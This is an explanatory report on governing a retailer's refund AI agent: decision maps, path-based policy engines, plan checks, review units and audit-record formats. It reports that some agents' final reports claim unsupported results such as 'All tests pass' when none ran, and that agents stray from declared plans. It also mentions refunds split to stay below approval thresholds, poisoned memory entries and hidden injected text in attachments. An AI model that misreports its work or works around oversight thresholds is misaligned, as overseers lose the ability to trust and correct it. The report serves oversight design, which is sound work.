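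Treating every retrieval and summary as a decision would be excessive, because the record of the later decision can often link back to them. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a single record per decision, covering the inputs, logic applied, confidence, authorisation and time. The paper reviews more than 25 existing formats, some of which can already express links to earlier steps. PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from, has relations such as "used" and "wasDerivedFrom". With these, the record of the credit restriction could show that the decision used a particular summary, which was derived from particular account entries.

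A link shows where something came from but not why it took that form. Solozobov notes that PROV has no specific way to describe the motivation for a course of action. The link from the restriction to the summary doesn't show why the courier's admission is missing. But a link is usually enough if the retailer has stored both the account entries and the summary, because a reviewer can compare them and notice the omission.

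A step needs its own decision point when it can exclude a case before there is any later record to link back to it. Suppose 2,600 complaints arrive in a day, and a program ranks them and passes the top 2,000 to the agent. The agent never runs on the other 600, so those customers have no refund or refusal record that could link to the ranking that excluded them.

The same is true of a result that many later decisions rely on. If the agent saves "probable serial claimant" to a customer's profile, every future run will treat it as fact. Darapaneni and colleagues describe how a false entry in an agent's memory, such as one saying that refunds of a certain kind need no review, can affect case after case while looking just like a legitimate entry. With only links, an auditor could trace each bad outcome back to the memory entry, but nobody would have been responsible for it when the agent wrote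 it. The fraud score also needs its own entry if the agent draws strongly on it, as in the SCHUFA case.

Dropped options are harder to record. The record of the plan can include an option the agent considered and rejected, such as leaving the credit alone, but not one it never considered. The retailer can reduce this problem by giving the agent a short list of options that every plan must address, such as a refund without a restriction and a referral to an employee.

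### One description for many tools

The retailer may have one tool for card refunds, another for store credit and a third for goodwill vouchers. If it writes its rules for each tool separately, it needs three versions of "an employee approves anything above $400", and a new gift-card tool would start out with no rule at all. A uniform description of actions avoids this. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe every action by its operation, resource, parameters, risk and context. For step 5, these might be:

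- **Operation:** give value to a customer
- **Resource:** the customer's order
- **Parameters:** $450, to the original card
- **Risk:** financial, hard to reverse
- **Context:** a complaint, with a fraud score of 0.81

A single rule about giving value to customers then covers all the tools. The context matters because an agent that is allowed to use a tool shouldn't always use it. Kaul and colleagues give the example of an agent allowed to issue refunds up to a limit. A refund within the limit might still need a manager's approval, or the company might have suspended refunds at the time.

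Designs differ in what they put into the description. *Faramesh* adds the actor and the "blast radius", meaning how much the action could affect. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adds the resource whose content most directly led the agent to propose the action. In the government example, that field would point to the scanned attachment containing the hidden text. Under *AIRGuard*, such content may inform an action, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise it. The system reduced the success rate of 91 attacks on one model from 36.3% to 5.5%, but it combines many checks, so the result can't be credited to this field. Identifying the single most influential resource is also partly guesswork when a model has read dozens of documents.

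How actions are labelled matters more than the number of fields. *AgentTrust* (2026) sorts actions into ten technical types, such as "file write", "shell command" and "API call", plus "unknown". The refund and the credit restriction could both be API calls, so a rule based on type alone could not separate them. *ActGov* (2026) attaches tags to tool calls, and one of its rules denies deletions by comparing a "delete" tag with what the task asked for. A retailer would want tags for business effects, such as "gives money" or "withdraws credit". The "unknown" type is still worth copying, because it shows when an action doesn't fit the list.

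Someone has to write the translation from tool calls to descriptions, and mistakes in it will affect every rule. In an example from *Faramesh*, the system reduces a "deploy" call and a "release" call to the same action, which works because someone specified that the two words mean the same thing. *Faramesh* also excludes hidden side effects of tools from its guarantees. If the refund tool has the hidden effect of closing the customer's warranty claim, the uniform description won't include it.

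### How to draw the map

The retailer should begin by listing the agent's tools and the permissions behind them. The agent may use the account tool only to look up customers and restrict credit, but its login might also let it close accounts, which past runs would not show. The list can also change without any action by the retailer, because many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which a server sends the agent its list of available tools at run time. The retailer can fix the permitted list in the harness, or have the harness treat any new tool as unknown.

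Next, the retailer collects sample runs to see how the agent uses its tools in practice. It should take some runs for every tool, and add runs that failed, ended in a refusal or went to an employee, because a purely random sample can miss rare actions. Credit restrictions occur in 2% of runs, so 100 random runs would include none about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). If an action occurs once in 1,000 runs, 300 random runs would include no examples of it about 74% of the time.

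Someone then records what each step in the sample changed, for whom, whether anyone can undo it, and what else the agent could have done. They should check the changes in the payment and account systems, since the agent's own messages may be wrong about what happened. Steps with similar effects go into one class with the same description, even if they use different tools.

Each class of decision needs an owner, who should have the authority to change the rule and be accountable for its results. For the credit restriction, the owner is the head of consumer credit, not the engineer who maintains the account tool. Where a fixed threshold determines the outcome, the owner of the class should also own the threshold.

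The retailer should test the draft map on runs that nobody used to write it. Two employees can independently mark the decisions in, say, 100 new runs, using only the map. If they disagree about a step, the definition is probably too vague, and if a step fits no class, the map is incomplete.

The map also needs revision whenever a tool, a permission or a standing instruction changes. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new tool servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, which suggests that new tools are becoming much easier to produce. A simple safeguard is to release a tool only once it has a class and an owner. Lowenstein Sandler expects companies to keep finding new places where AI decides as their monitoring improves. It advises them to start with three to five such places that affect customers or employees in regulated or sensitive areas, and to map those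 completely before mapping others.

For the refund agent, the finished map might look like this:

| Step | Tests it passes | On the map? | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the complaint | None | No. The plan's record links to it | – |
| 2. Look up the order and account | None | No. The plan's record links to the query and the result | – |
| 3. Get the fraud score | Rights, if the score largely settles the outcome | Yes, as a risk assessment | Head of fraud prevention |
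| 4. Write the plan | Choice | Yes, as the outcome of the case, including refusals | Head of customer service |
| 5. Refund $450 | Outside change, hard to reverse | Yes, as value given to a customer | Head of customer service |
| 6. Restrict pay-later credit | Outside change, rights | Yes, as credit withdrawn | Head of consumer credit |
| 7. E-mail the customer | Outside change, irreversible | Only if it offers something that steps 5 and 6 don't include | Head of customer service |

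The e-mail passes two tests, but in most runs it doesn't count as a decision because it only reports what other records already contain. But if the model writes the text freely, it could promise the customer another $100. Simple code can compare any amount in the e-mail with the refund and send mismatches to an employee, although it won't catch a promise made without figures.

### Agents that can run any code

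This procedure assumes that someone can list what the agent is able to do, but many agents can write and run code or operate a whole computer, and have no fixed list of actions. *OS-SPEAR* (2026) lists the usual actions of an agent that works through a screen, including clicking at a position, typing text, going back and waiting. The effect of a click depends on its position, so one click might issue a refund and another slightly to the left might cancel it. This problem affects a growing share of agents. Stein attributes the rise in tools that modify things to general-purpose tools, which let an agent use a browser or a computer.

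Even the full text of a command may not reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that deletes old build files and rebuilds the program in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another, because a file there defines "clean" differently.

The Caper system classifies a command by what it does. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there and traces its effects. A language model then reads a short report of changed files, attempted connections and access to secrets, and compares these with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot. Of 682 tasks that could cause harm, 6.7% did so with Caper, against 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. In a second set, which hid the damage inside ordinary-looking tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm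 with Caper, against at least 35.3% with the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. Each system ran each task only once, but the differences are large.

The decision point is then when the effects are accepted, whatever code produced them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system based on a similar idea: the agent works on staged copies, and only the user can commit the changes. Recording effects is also more reliable than recording tool calls. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a log of the agent's own file operations misses files changed by shell commands, so the system it describes takes a snapshot at every step that modifies files.

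Trying a command and rolling it back works only if its effects stay inside the workspace. Wu and colleagues disable outside network access because a rollback can't recall data that has already left. A refund sent to a payment service also leaves the workspace, so a rollback can't undo it. Rules enforced in the operating system have a similar limit. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules at this level, so they apply to any program the agent writes. However, it would need further extensions to cover changes inside a separate service, such as an edit to that service's database.

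An agent can write any number of programs, but it can change only the outside systems it has credentials for, so the retailer can use the agent's permissions to list those systems. Thatikonda recommends giving the agent no credentials for live systems and having it send structured requests to a separate service that has them. The refund agent could then analyse data with any code, while every refund would still go through one tool with a known place on the map.

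Decision points are harder to define when an agent works in a browser while logged in as an employee, because it has all of that employee's permissions. If a retailer runs its own billing system, it can place the decision point there, where the system can identify a refund whichever button the agent clicked. The retailer can't do this on another company's website. It can make the agent stop before submitting any form, or give the agent an account with fewer permissions, but it can't list in advance everything the site would let the agent do.

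## How finely should an organisation divide an agent's work?

The retailer's decision map lists the refund and the credit restriction as separate decision points. The retailer still has to decide whether software and employees should judge each one alone, or together with the plan, the rest of the run or the customer's earlier complaints. Granularity is the size of the unit they judge. The retailer can choose different sizes for logging, automatic checks and human review.

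### Five possible units

The smallest unit is a single call to the model, and the largest is every run that affects the same customer or budget. For the refund agent, they compare as follows:

| Unit | Number a day | What it shows | What it hides | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | About 12,000 | The text the model received and produced | Whether anything happened as a result | Developers |
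| Tool call | About 10,000 | One lookup, change or message | The reason for it, and what else the agent did | Developers, and software that checks limits |
| Plan | 2,000 | What the agent intends to do | What it then does | An employee who knows the refund rules |
| Whole run | 2,000 | How the agent handled one complaint | Patterns across complaints | A complaints manager or an auditor |
| All runs for one customer or budget | Depends on the grouping | Totals and repetition | The circumstances of each case | Fraud or finance staff |

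Each run has at least six model calls, one before each of its five usual tool calls and one for the final message. Developers need records of these calls to debug the agent, but even technical users don't read everything. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described skipping an agent's displayed reasoning or giving up on it because there was too much. One felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". An employee who handles complaints is unlikely to read more than these practitioners did.

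Tool calls are easier for software to check than for people. A refund call has an amount and an order number, so code can compare the amount with a limit at once. But the call doesn't show a reviewer why the agent chose that amount.

The plan is the smallest unit that lets an employee see the refund and the restriction together, and question the combination, before either takes effect.

A record of the whole run shows what the agent did only if it comes from the log, but people often read the agent's own final report instead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. The sessions had a median of 59 actions, and on average a report referred to only about one action in eleven. Some reports also included claims that the log didn't support, such as "All tests pass" when the agent had run none.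 The refund agent's runs are much shorter, so its reports would probably omit less, but omitting the credit restriction alone would be enough to mislead a manager.

Only records that cover several runs show that one customer has had five refunds in a month, or that the agent has nearly used up the day's refund budget. Finance staff could work with these totals, but they would still have to open the individual runs to check whether each refund was justified.

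### How much time review would take

If an employee spends one minute on each of the 10,000 tool calls, review takes about 167 hours a day, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Most of the calls are lookups. Without them, the remaining 4,040 calls (2,000 refunds, 2,000 e-mails and 40 credit restrictions) would take about 67 hours a day, still more than eight people's work.

A larger unit doesn't necessarily save time. If an employee needs five minutes to read a whole run properly, 2,000 runs also take 167 hours. Employees save time by reviewing only selected cases. Suppose 100 refunds a day exceed $400 and employees review only those and the 40 restrictions. Each review takes three minutes because the employee has to look at the surrounding case, so the 140 reviews take 7 hours. That total counts a run with both a large refund and a restriction as two reviews, so grouping them by run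 would take slightly less time. Whether the reviews are worth seven hours a day depends on what they prevent.

This choice leaves 1,900 refunds a day without review, and an agent that keeps each refund below the $400 threshold never has to wait for an employee.

### Violations that no single step contains

Suppose the agent pays the $450 as three refunds of $150. Each refund is below the threshold, so a check on each call would allow all three. This can happen without anyone intending to avoid the check, for example if the customer returned three $150 chairs and the agent refunded them one at a time.

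*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in a day, it spends $270 and breaks the daily limit. A more accurate check on single purchases wouldn't help, because each one is within its limit. The company also needs to check the daily total. Financial regulation already has rules of this kind against "structuring", which means splitting a transaction into smaller ones to avoid a limit.

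The total has to cover the right payments. If the agent makes all three refunds in one run, a total per run is enough. If the customer complains on three different days, the retailer needs a total per order or per customer. If one person uses three accounts, a total per customer works only if the retailer has linked the accounts. Kurady and colleagues point out that keeping more logs can't correct a total that covers the wrong group of payments.

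Runs that happen at the same time can also exceed a shared limit. Suppose the agent may refund $10,000 a day and has already paid $9,800. Two runs check the budget at the same moment, each finds $200 left, and each pays $150, which brings the day's total to $10,100. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, includes outstanding reservations in its daily, weekly and monthly totals. If a run has to reserve $150 before it pays, the other run finds only $50 left.

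A check can also come too early. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a manager must see any application with more than $250,000 in past losses. An agent reads a document that lists $210,000, so the application passes. A later document adds $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000, but nothing repeats the check and the insurer sends a quote. The refund agent could make the same mistake by checking the amount when it writes the plan and adding a delivery charge afterwards. Repeating the check just before payment would prevent this. These examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how common such violations are.

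The same problem arises when no amounts are involved. An agent may have permission to read a customer database and to e-mail people outside the company. If it reads a list of customers and sends the list to a stranger, software that checks each call separately will allow both, although together they leak customer data.

The retailer's refund agent looks up an account and then e-mails the customer in every run, so flagging every outside e-mail that follows a database read would produce 2,000 alerts a day and be useless. A better rule compares the recipient of the e-mail at step 7 with the address on the account that the agent read at step 2, which requires data from both steps. This rule would still miss an e-mail that goes to the right address but contains another customer's details.

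### Rules that take the path into account

The most general account of such rules is *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, which Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy published in March 2026. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The result is the probability that the agent's next action would violate the policy. The function has four inputs:

- **A** is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
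- **P** is the path so far, meaning each completed step with its type, input and output.
- **s\*** is the proposed action, with its type and input. It has no output yet, because the agent hasn't carried it out.
- **Σ** is the organisation's shared state, which holds facts that are missing from this agent's path, such as which data other agents have read.

For the last of the three $150 refunds, *A* identifies the refund agent and *s\** is a refund of $150. *P* contains the earlier refunds if they happened in the same run; if not, Σ has to supply them. The policy adds up the amounts and returns 1 if the total exceeds $400 and no employee has approved it, and 0 otherwise.

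The function must be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. An auditor can then recompute an old answer if the log contains all four inputs as they stood at the time.

Most of the paper's example policies return only 0 or 1, but one that covers data leaving the company returns values in between. Each tool call that reads data has a sensitivity level, and the score for sending anything outside the company is the highest level so far divided by the top of the scale. If account data has level 6 out of 10, an outside e-mail scores 0.6 after the agent looks up an account. An outside e-mail sent before the agent has read anything sensitive scores 0.

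A policy engine, which is a policy decision point that also maintains the shared state, combines the scores of all the policies:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Scores of 0.1 and 0.6 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. Depending on thresholds the organisation sets, the engine allows the action, pauses the run to add guidance or ask a person, or blocks the action and ends the run.

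Access control is a special case of this function. It uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 if that type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. It ignores the path, the details of the action and the shared state, so an agent with permission to make refunds gets the same result for its first refund as for its third, and for $45 as for $4,500. An instruction in the prompt makes a violation less likely, but it isn't a policy in this sense because nothing checks the action against it.

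Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* that research on history-based access control had already established that whether an operation should be allowed can depend on what happened before it. In their example, an agent may select an unreviewed version of a program or direct customers' traffic to the selected version, but it may do both only if a review takes place in between.

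In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) writes that widely used policy engines evaluate each request independently, and argues that adding a session's history to their input harms both correctness and speed. Kaptein and colleagues propose a dedicated engine that keeps a short summary of each run, including the highest sensitivity level so far and whether anyone has given approval. It updates the summary after each step, so it doesn't need to reread the whole path.

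The framework is a conceptual proposal that the paper doesn't test with experiments. Its biggest gap is calibration. A score of 0.7 should mean that about 70% of actions with that score turn out to be violations, but checking this would require a large set of runs that people have labelled as violations or not. Kyvvu, a company where two of the paper's authors work, sells a product based on the framework, but the product treats the scores as measures of severity rather than probabilities.

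The combined score has the same weakness, because its formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' violations are statistically independent. If two policies use the same fraud score, the formula counts one concern twice. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which might block an action that none of them would block alone.

The paper also proposes a risk budget, under which an organisation gets as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit. The budget counts only the score at the last step of each run. Taken literally, this means an agent could e-mail confidential data to a stranger, then look up an order and finish with a score of 0 under the sensitivity policy. The retailer would do better to count the highest score in each run. The framework also assumes that agents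 don't deliberately plan around the thresholds.

Zhu and Wang provide some experimental support for path-based rules. They tested a related system on 96 cases, half of which drifted from the approved task. The system stopped all 48 cases that drifted and completed all 48 harmless ones. A comparison system that followed the sequence of actions missed 11 violations because they depended on other facts, such as which resource an action used or whether the approval was out of date. Zhu and Wang defined every permitted action and state in advance, which is much easier for a set of test cases than for customers' complaints. Their result shows that these rules can work when the retailer has specified the relevant facts correctly.

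*SARC* (2026) starts from each rule and identifies the point in the agent's loop where software can enforce it. This is compatible with the path-based approach, since SARC's checks could use policies of the form above.

### Checking the plan before it runs

A path-based check happens just before each action, which can be too late. If the policy engine refuses the credit restriction at step 6, the agent will already have paid the refund at step 5. By checking the plan, the retailer can reject the combination before the agent acts.

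*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks an agent's plan and lets the agent call tools only once the plan passes. The agent writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and the system turns the code into a model of every state the plan could reach, including both branches of each condition. A program called a model checker then searches for a path that breaks a rule. One rule requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If a plan leaves out the approval, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the language model uses it to repair the plan. Rules about actual values, such as the amount of a payment, may still need a check during the run. The system also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

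Comparing plans can also reveal unnecessary access to data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares two plans for writing a report. In the first, the agent processes approved records locally. In the second, it retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be essential to that plan, so the excess is visible only in comparison with the first plan, not in a check of each call.

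The main objection to plan checks is that agents often depart from their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then act in an ordinary agent loop. On three of four benchmarks, the agents carried out all the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the fourth, the range was 42% to 68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. In a simulated home, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, but to plans of six or seven steps in only 5% to 21%.

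These figures are rough because they rely on an automatic checker to judge whether the actions matched the plan. The checker agreed only modestly with human judges, who agreed with each other to about the same degree. Larger models might also follow plans more faithfully than the three tested. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a similar tendency in real use. Across 2,646 coding sessions with a recorded plan, agents abandoned 28% of planned steps on average. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. An employee who approved a plan and later read the report could therefore find that they matched, even though the agent had done something else.

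Departing from a plan isn't always a fault. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between how far an agent departed from its plan and whether developers later changed its code. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that one model often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. Agents also departed from plans that put the steps in a poor order. An agent plans before it has seen all the evidence, so following the plan strictly can make the agent less useful. The refund agent, for example, should change its plan if it learns halfway through that the courier has found the parcel.

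One remedy is to have code enforce the plan. Oota and colleagues preserved the structure of plans by letting code, rather than the model, control the order of the steps. Deloitte's *Governing Agentic AI Through an Agent Action Enforcement Layer* proposes that software issue a short-lived token for each approved action, listing the action's exact parameters, and that a gateway block any action without a matching token. Deloitte, a consultancy, offers no test results for the design. The gateway would block a harmless extra lookup as well as an unplanned credit restriction.

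A looser approach is to fix what the agent may do and let the plan change within those limits. In *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), software checks the plan, then checks each call at execution, because "plans are revised; the grant is not". The refund agent could add lookups freely, but it would have to resubmit its plan to increase the refund or add a restriction that the approved plan didn't contain.

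The retailer should have software, not people, compare the agent's actions with its plan, because people who approve plans tend to rely on them too much. *Waypoint* (2026) cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust, and that developers sometimes assume an agent followed its plan to reduce the code they have to review. It also reports that engineers approved 82% of the plans from HULA, a coding agent that needs approval before it starts. This figure doesn't show how many of the plans deserved approval.

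### Log finely, decide on the path, review coarsely

The retailer can log every tool call, have software check each consequential call against the path, and ask employees to review whole cases, since no single unit of work suits all three purposes.

The argument for fine logging is that the retailer can combine small records later but can't split a large one. If the log contains only "complaint handled, $450 paid", nobody can tell that the agent made three refunds. Fine logs also preserve information that the agent discards. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer's agents should send any application with three or more problems to a senior employee. They find four problems in one application, but then one component corrects an address, another merges a duplicate and a third dismisses a small discrepancy. The final check counts one problem and lets the application through.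 Software can count all four only if the log still contains the three that the components removed.

The log should link each event to everything it concerns, including the run, the order, the customer and the budget. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) describes logs of this type, which let analysts choose the unit of analysis afterwards. Requiring each event to belong to a single case can distort the data. For example, if one $450 refund covers two orders and the log copies it under each, the recorded refund total is $900.

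Automatic checks need the path because of the violations described above, but a check that works for one unit may not work for another. *StepGuard* (2026) tested a safety model that another team had adapted for agents. It judged whole runs better than the general model it was based on, but judged single steps worse.

The main reasons for coarse review are time and context. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits before they delegate a task, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. According to *Waypoint*, developers rarely watch agents as they work. The retailer therefore shouldn't count on employees to follow each step as it happens. It can give them one file for each of the 140 flagged actions, with the complaint, the plan, the action and the lookups that led to it.

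It is less certain that such files lead to better decisions. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. With a display organised around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. The retailer can expect coarse review to save time, but it would have to test whether its employees also catch more mistakes.

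This approach also costs more than using the same unit for logging and review. Storage can grow quickly because the harness sends the conversation so far to the model with every call. If each step of a 60-step run adds 1,000 words, the full prompts total about 1.8 million words, while the additions alone total 60,000. Storing only the additions is enough if the log also records each time the harness shortens the conversation.

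A detailed log also collects the personal data that the retailer is trying to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest two tiers of access, in which auditors could see the scores and decisions fairly freely, but only people investigating an incident could open the customer's messages and account data. The retailer also needs to be careful about what it calculates for each customer, because a sum of refunds is a simple record, but a "refund risk" level based on past complaints would probably count as profiling under the GDPR.

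Shared state is the hardest part to run. Kyvvu's product updates its shared state with a delay, so it can miss violations when many agents act at once. The retailer can prevent this by making runs wait for each other, but the amount of delay depends on the unit. Two runs for the same customer seldom overlap, so they would rarely have to wait. All 2,000 runs draw on the same daily budget, so enforcing a strict total could delay many of them. The retailer could divide the budget into shares, one for each group of runs, and move money between them when one runs low.

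### When to change the unit

The retailer should divide the work more finely when one step contains several actions. If developers let the refund agent write scripts, for example, one log entry could cover several refunds. Kaptein and colleagues suggest treating each script run as a process with its own governed steps.

A plan with three actions is easy to approve and fairly likely to be carried out unchanged. If the agent begins to handle disputes that last for weeks, approving a 30-step plan at the start would mean little, because the plan would probably change. The retailer could instead divide the work into stages, approve one at a time and have the agent write a new plan after each.

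Employees' behaviour can show that the unit of review is too small. If they regularly open a customer's earlier complaints before deciding on a restriction, the file should include those complaints.

The retailer can look for splitting by counting the customers whose refunds in a month total more than $400, although no single refund exceeds that amount. Some of them will have had several bad orders. But if their number rises after the retailer introduces the $400 threshold, the retailer should apply the threshold to each customer's monthly total instead of to each refund.

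## What should be recorded at each decision point?

Each decision point on the retailer's map needs a decision record, a stored entry that shows the decision, the information behind it and the authority for it. The retailer can work out the fields from what customers, managers and auditors will ask later. Most of their questions, however worded, are about five things: what the agent knew, what it proposed, which rule applied, who authorised the action and what happened.

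### The fields, and a full record of the $450 refund

The record should contain the inputs the agent used, not whatever the retailer's databases hold when someone asks. If the agent retrieved only the past year's orders, the record has to show that. Each input also needs a source, because a customer's claim that a parcel never arrived is weaker evidence than the courier's tracking data, and a time, because a fraud score can change overnight.

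The proposal should include the exact action and the main alternatives. The rule needs a version number, since the retailer may have changed its $400 threshold by the time the customer complains. An approval needs a name, a scope and an expiry time. The result should come from the payment service rather than the agent.

Records should include approvals and times, which many logs lack. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a test in which Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing agent logs through software that checks rules about sequences of actions. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. As a result, the general rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

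The record below assumes that the customer's parcel never arrived and that an employee must approve any refund above $400.

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision is this? | Number, class and owner | D-5501, value given to a customer, head of customer service |
| | Run and plan | Run R-20931, plan 1 (refund $450 and restrict pay-later credit) |
| What did the agent know? | Complaint | Parcel never arrived. Source: customer, unverified. Full text in restricted store |
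| | Order | $450, paid by card. Source: order system, 10:01:40 |
| | Fraud score | 0.81. Source: outside service, model version 6, 10:01:52 |
| | Courier's tracking data | Not requested |
| What did it propose? | Action | Refund $450 to the original card |
| | Alternatives | Send the goods again, or refer the case to an employee |
| | Agent's stated reason | Full text in restricted store |
| | Versions | Model, prompt and harness versions |
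| Which rule applied? | Rule | Refund policy 12, rule 4: an employee approves refunds above $400 |
| | Result of the check | Ask a person, 10:02:12 |
| Who authorised it? | Approver | Employee 17, complaints team, 10:14:05 |
| | Scope | One refund of $450 on this order, valid until 10:44:05 |
| | Material shown to approver | Complaint, order, fraud score and full plan |
| What happened? | Attempts | One, sent 10:14:32. Approval used once |
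| | Result | Payment service confirmed $450 at 10:14:35, reference P-9917 |

The entry "not requested" shows that the agent skipped the tracking data, whereas an empty field could also mean that the data was lost from the log. The list of material shown to the approver shows whether employee 17 saw the credit restriction as well as the refund.

The harness can't write this record all at once, because the check, the approval and the payment happen at different times. It should add an entry for each under the same decision number instead of overwriting earlier entries. The credit restriction needs its own record, linked to the same plan, with a field that shows whether the reason was suspected fraud or doubt about the customer's ability to pay.

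### What the published formats add

Solozobov sorts the fields of a decision record into six groups: context, logic, links to other decisions and systems, quality indicators, human overrides, and times. The schema is most useful for separating replaying a decision from evaluating it, which are often confused in logging. In Solozobov's example, a transaction scores 0.72, just below the 0.75 threshold for human review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. Investigators may be able to reproduce the score from the model version and inputs alone, but to judge the decision they also need the threshold, the reasons for choosing it, and the rules the software applied.

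The schema has three tiers. A light record has only the required fields, a sampled one adds shortened logic and context, and a full one fills in all six groups. The retailer could keep full records for credit restrictions and refunds above $400, and light ones for the other 1,900 refunds a day. Random sampling is a poor choice for decisions customers may dispute. If the retailer kept fuller records for a random 5% of small refunds, it would have only a light record for about 19 of every 20 that customers disputed.

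Based on analysis rather than a test, Solozobov judges that systems with fixed rules can complete five of the six groups by design, while agents can complete none unless the schema is extended. The judgment about agents seems too pessimistic for a single agent with a decision map, since the map specifies where each record belongs.

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, ties the level of detail to risk in *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, which defines four tiers. Tier 0 keeps almost nothing. Tier 1 keeps enough data, prompts and tool calls to reproduce what happened. Tier 2 adds reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call, and Tier 3 adds full context and protection against tampering. FINOS asks companies to write down why they chose a tier, a practice worth copying. It also interprets Article 12 of the EU AI Act as requiring more than Tiers 0 and 1 provide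 for high-risk systems.

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* is a draft for its toolkit for governing agents. The basic log entry requires a time, an event type, the agent, the action and the decision (allow, deny, ask a person or allow with a warning). A longer entry has fields for the approver and the policy version, but both are optional, so a log can follow the specification without showing who approved a refund or under which version of the rules. Version 1.0 also leaves both fields out of the entry's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, so someone could replace the approver's identity and the hash would still match. Microsoft plans to include both fields in the hash in version 1.1.

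The specification also describes a "Decision Bill of Materials", which software assembles on request from several logs. It sensibly marks each value as observed or inferred. But by default, the software searches for audit events only within five seconds of the decision. Employee 17 approved the refund about 12 minutes after the check, so the retailer would have to widen the search to find the approval. The completeness score wouldn't show that the approval was missing, because the approver isn't one of the five fields it counts.

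*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* focuses on how people and AI systems work together. Its schema covers transfers of authority, checkpoints for human oversight, misunderstandings and their correction, and ownership of the final decision. It also compares the system's declared role with its observed role. For example, the retailer might describe its agent as an assistant that recommends refunds, when in practice employees approve every recommendation without reading it. A log of the declared role alone would not show this. The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring process and a real dispute over advice from Air Canada's chatbot, but these examples can't show whether the extra fields improve audits.

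Several other proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) divides records into interactions with people, actions, delegations of authority and changes in authority. The user's software, the agent and any outside service each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request has passed through the agents of a booking agency and an airline, and without linked records the user can't tell which agent was at fault.

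*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) gives a detailed list of fields for a single log, including whether the harness wrote an entry before or after the action. The March version of the draft works through a £500 payment in six entries: the start of the session, a sanctions check, its result, the decision, the payment call and the end of the session. The decision entry gives a confidence of 0.97, the name of the payment policy and the number of alternatives, but not what the alternatives were. The payment's details appear only as a hash, and there is no entry for the payment service's reply. An auditor would need other records to find out who received the £500 and whether it arrived.

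The IETF has not endorsed any of these drafts. They are individual proposals, which anyone can submit, and they lapse after six months unless a new version replaces them. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes records for regulators to inspect and is due to expire on 24 November 2026. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a working group on the subject in May, and *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) still described the group as proposed in August. Solozobov's schema and the interaction-trace schema are also researchers' proposals. The retailer can borrow fields from all these drafts and schemas but can't use any of them as an agreed standard.

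The ordinary step log is closer to having a common format. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives monitoring tools shared names for events. In 2025 it still classed its conventions for generative AI as under development. They cover model calls, agent invocations and tool executions, each of which becomes a span, a timed entry with a link to the operation that started it. A span can include the agent, model, tool and tool call ID. Prompts and replies are optional because they may contain sensitive data.

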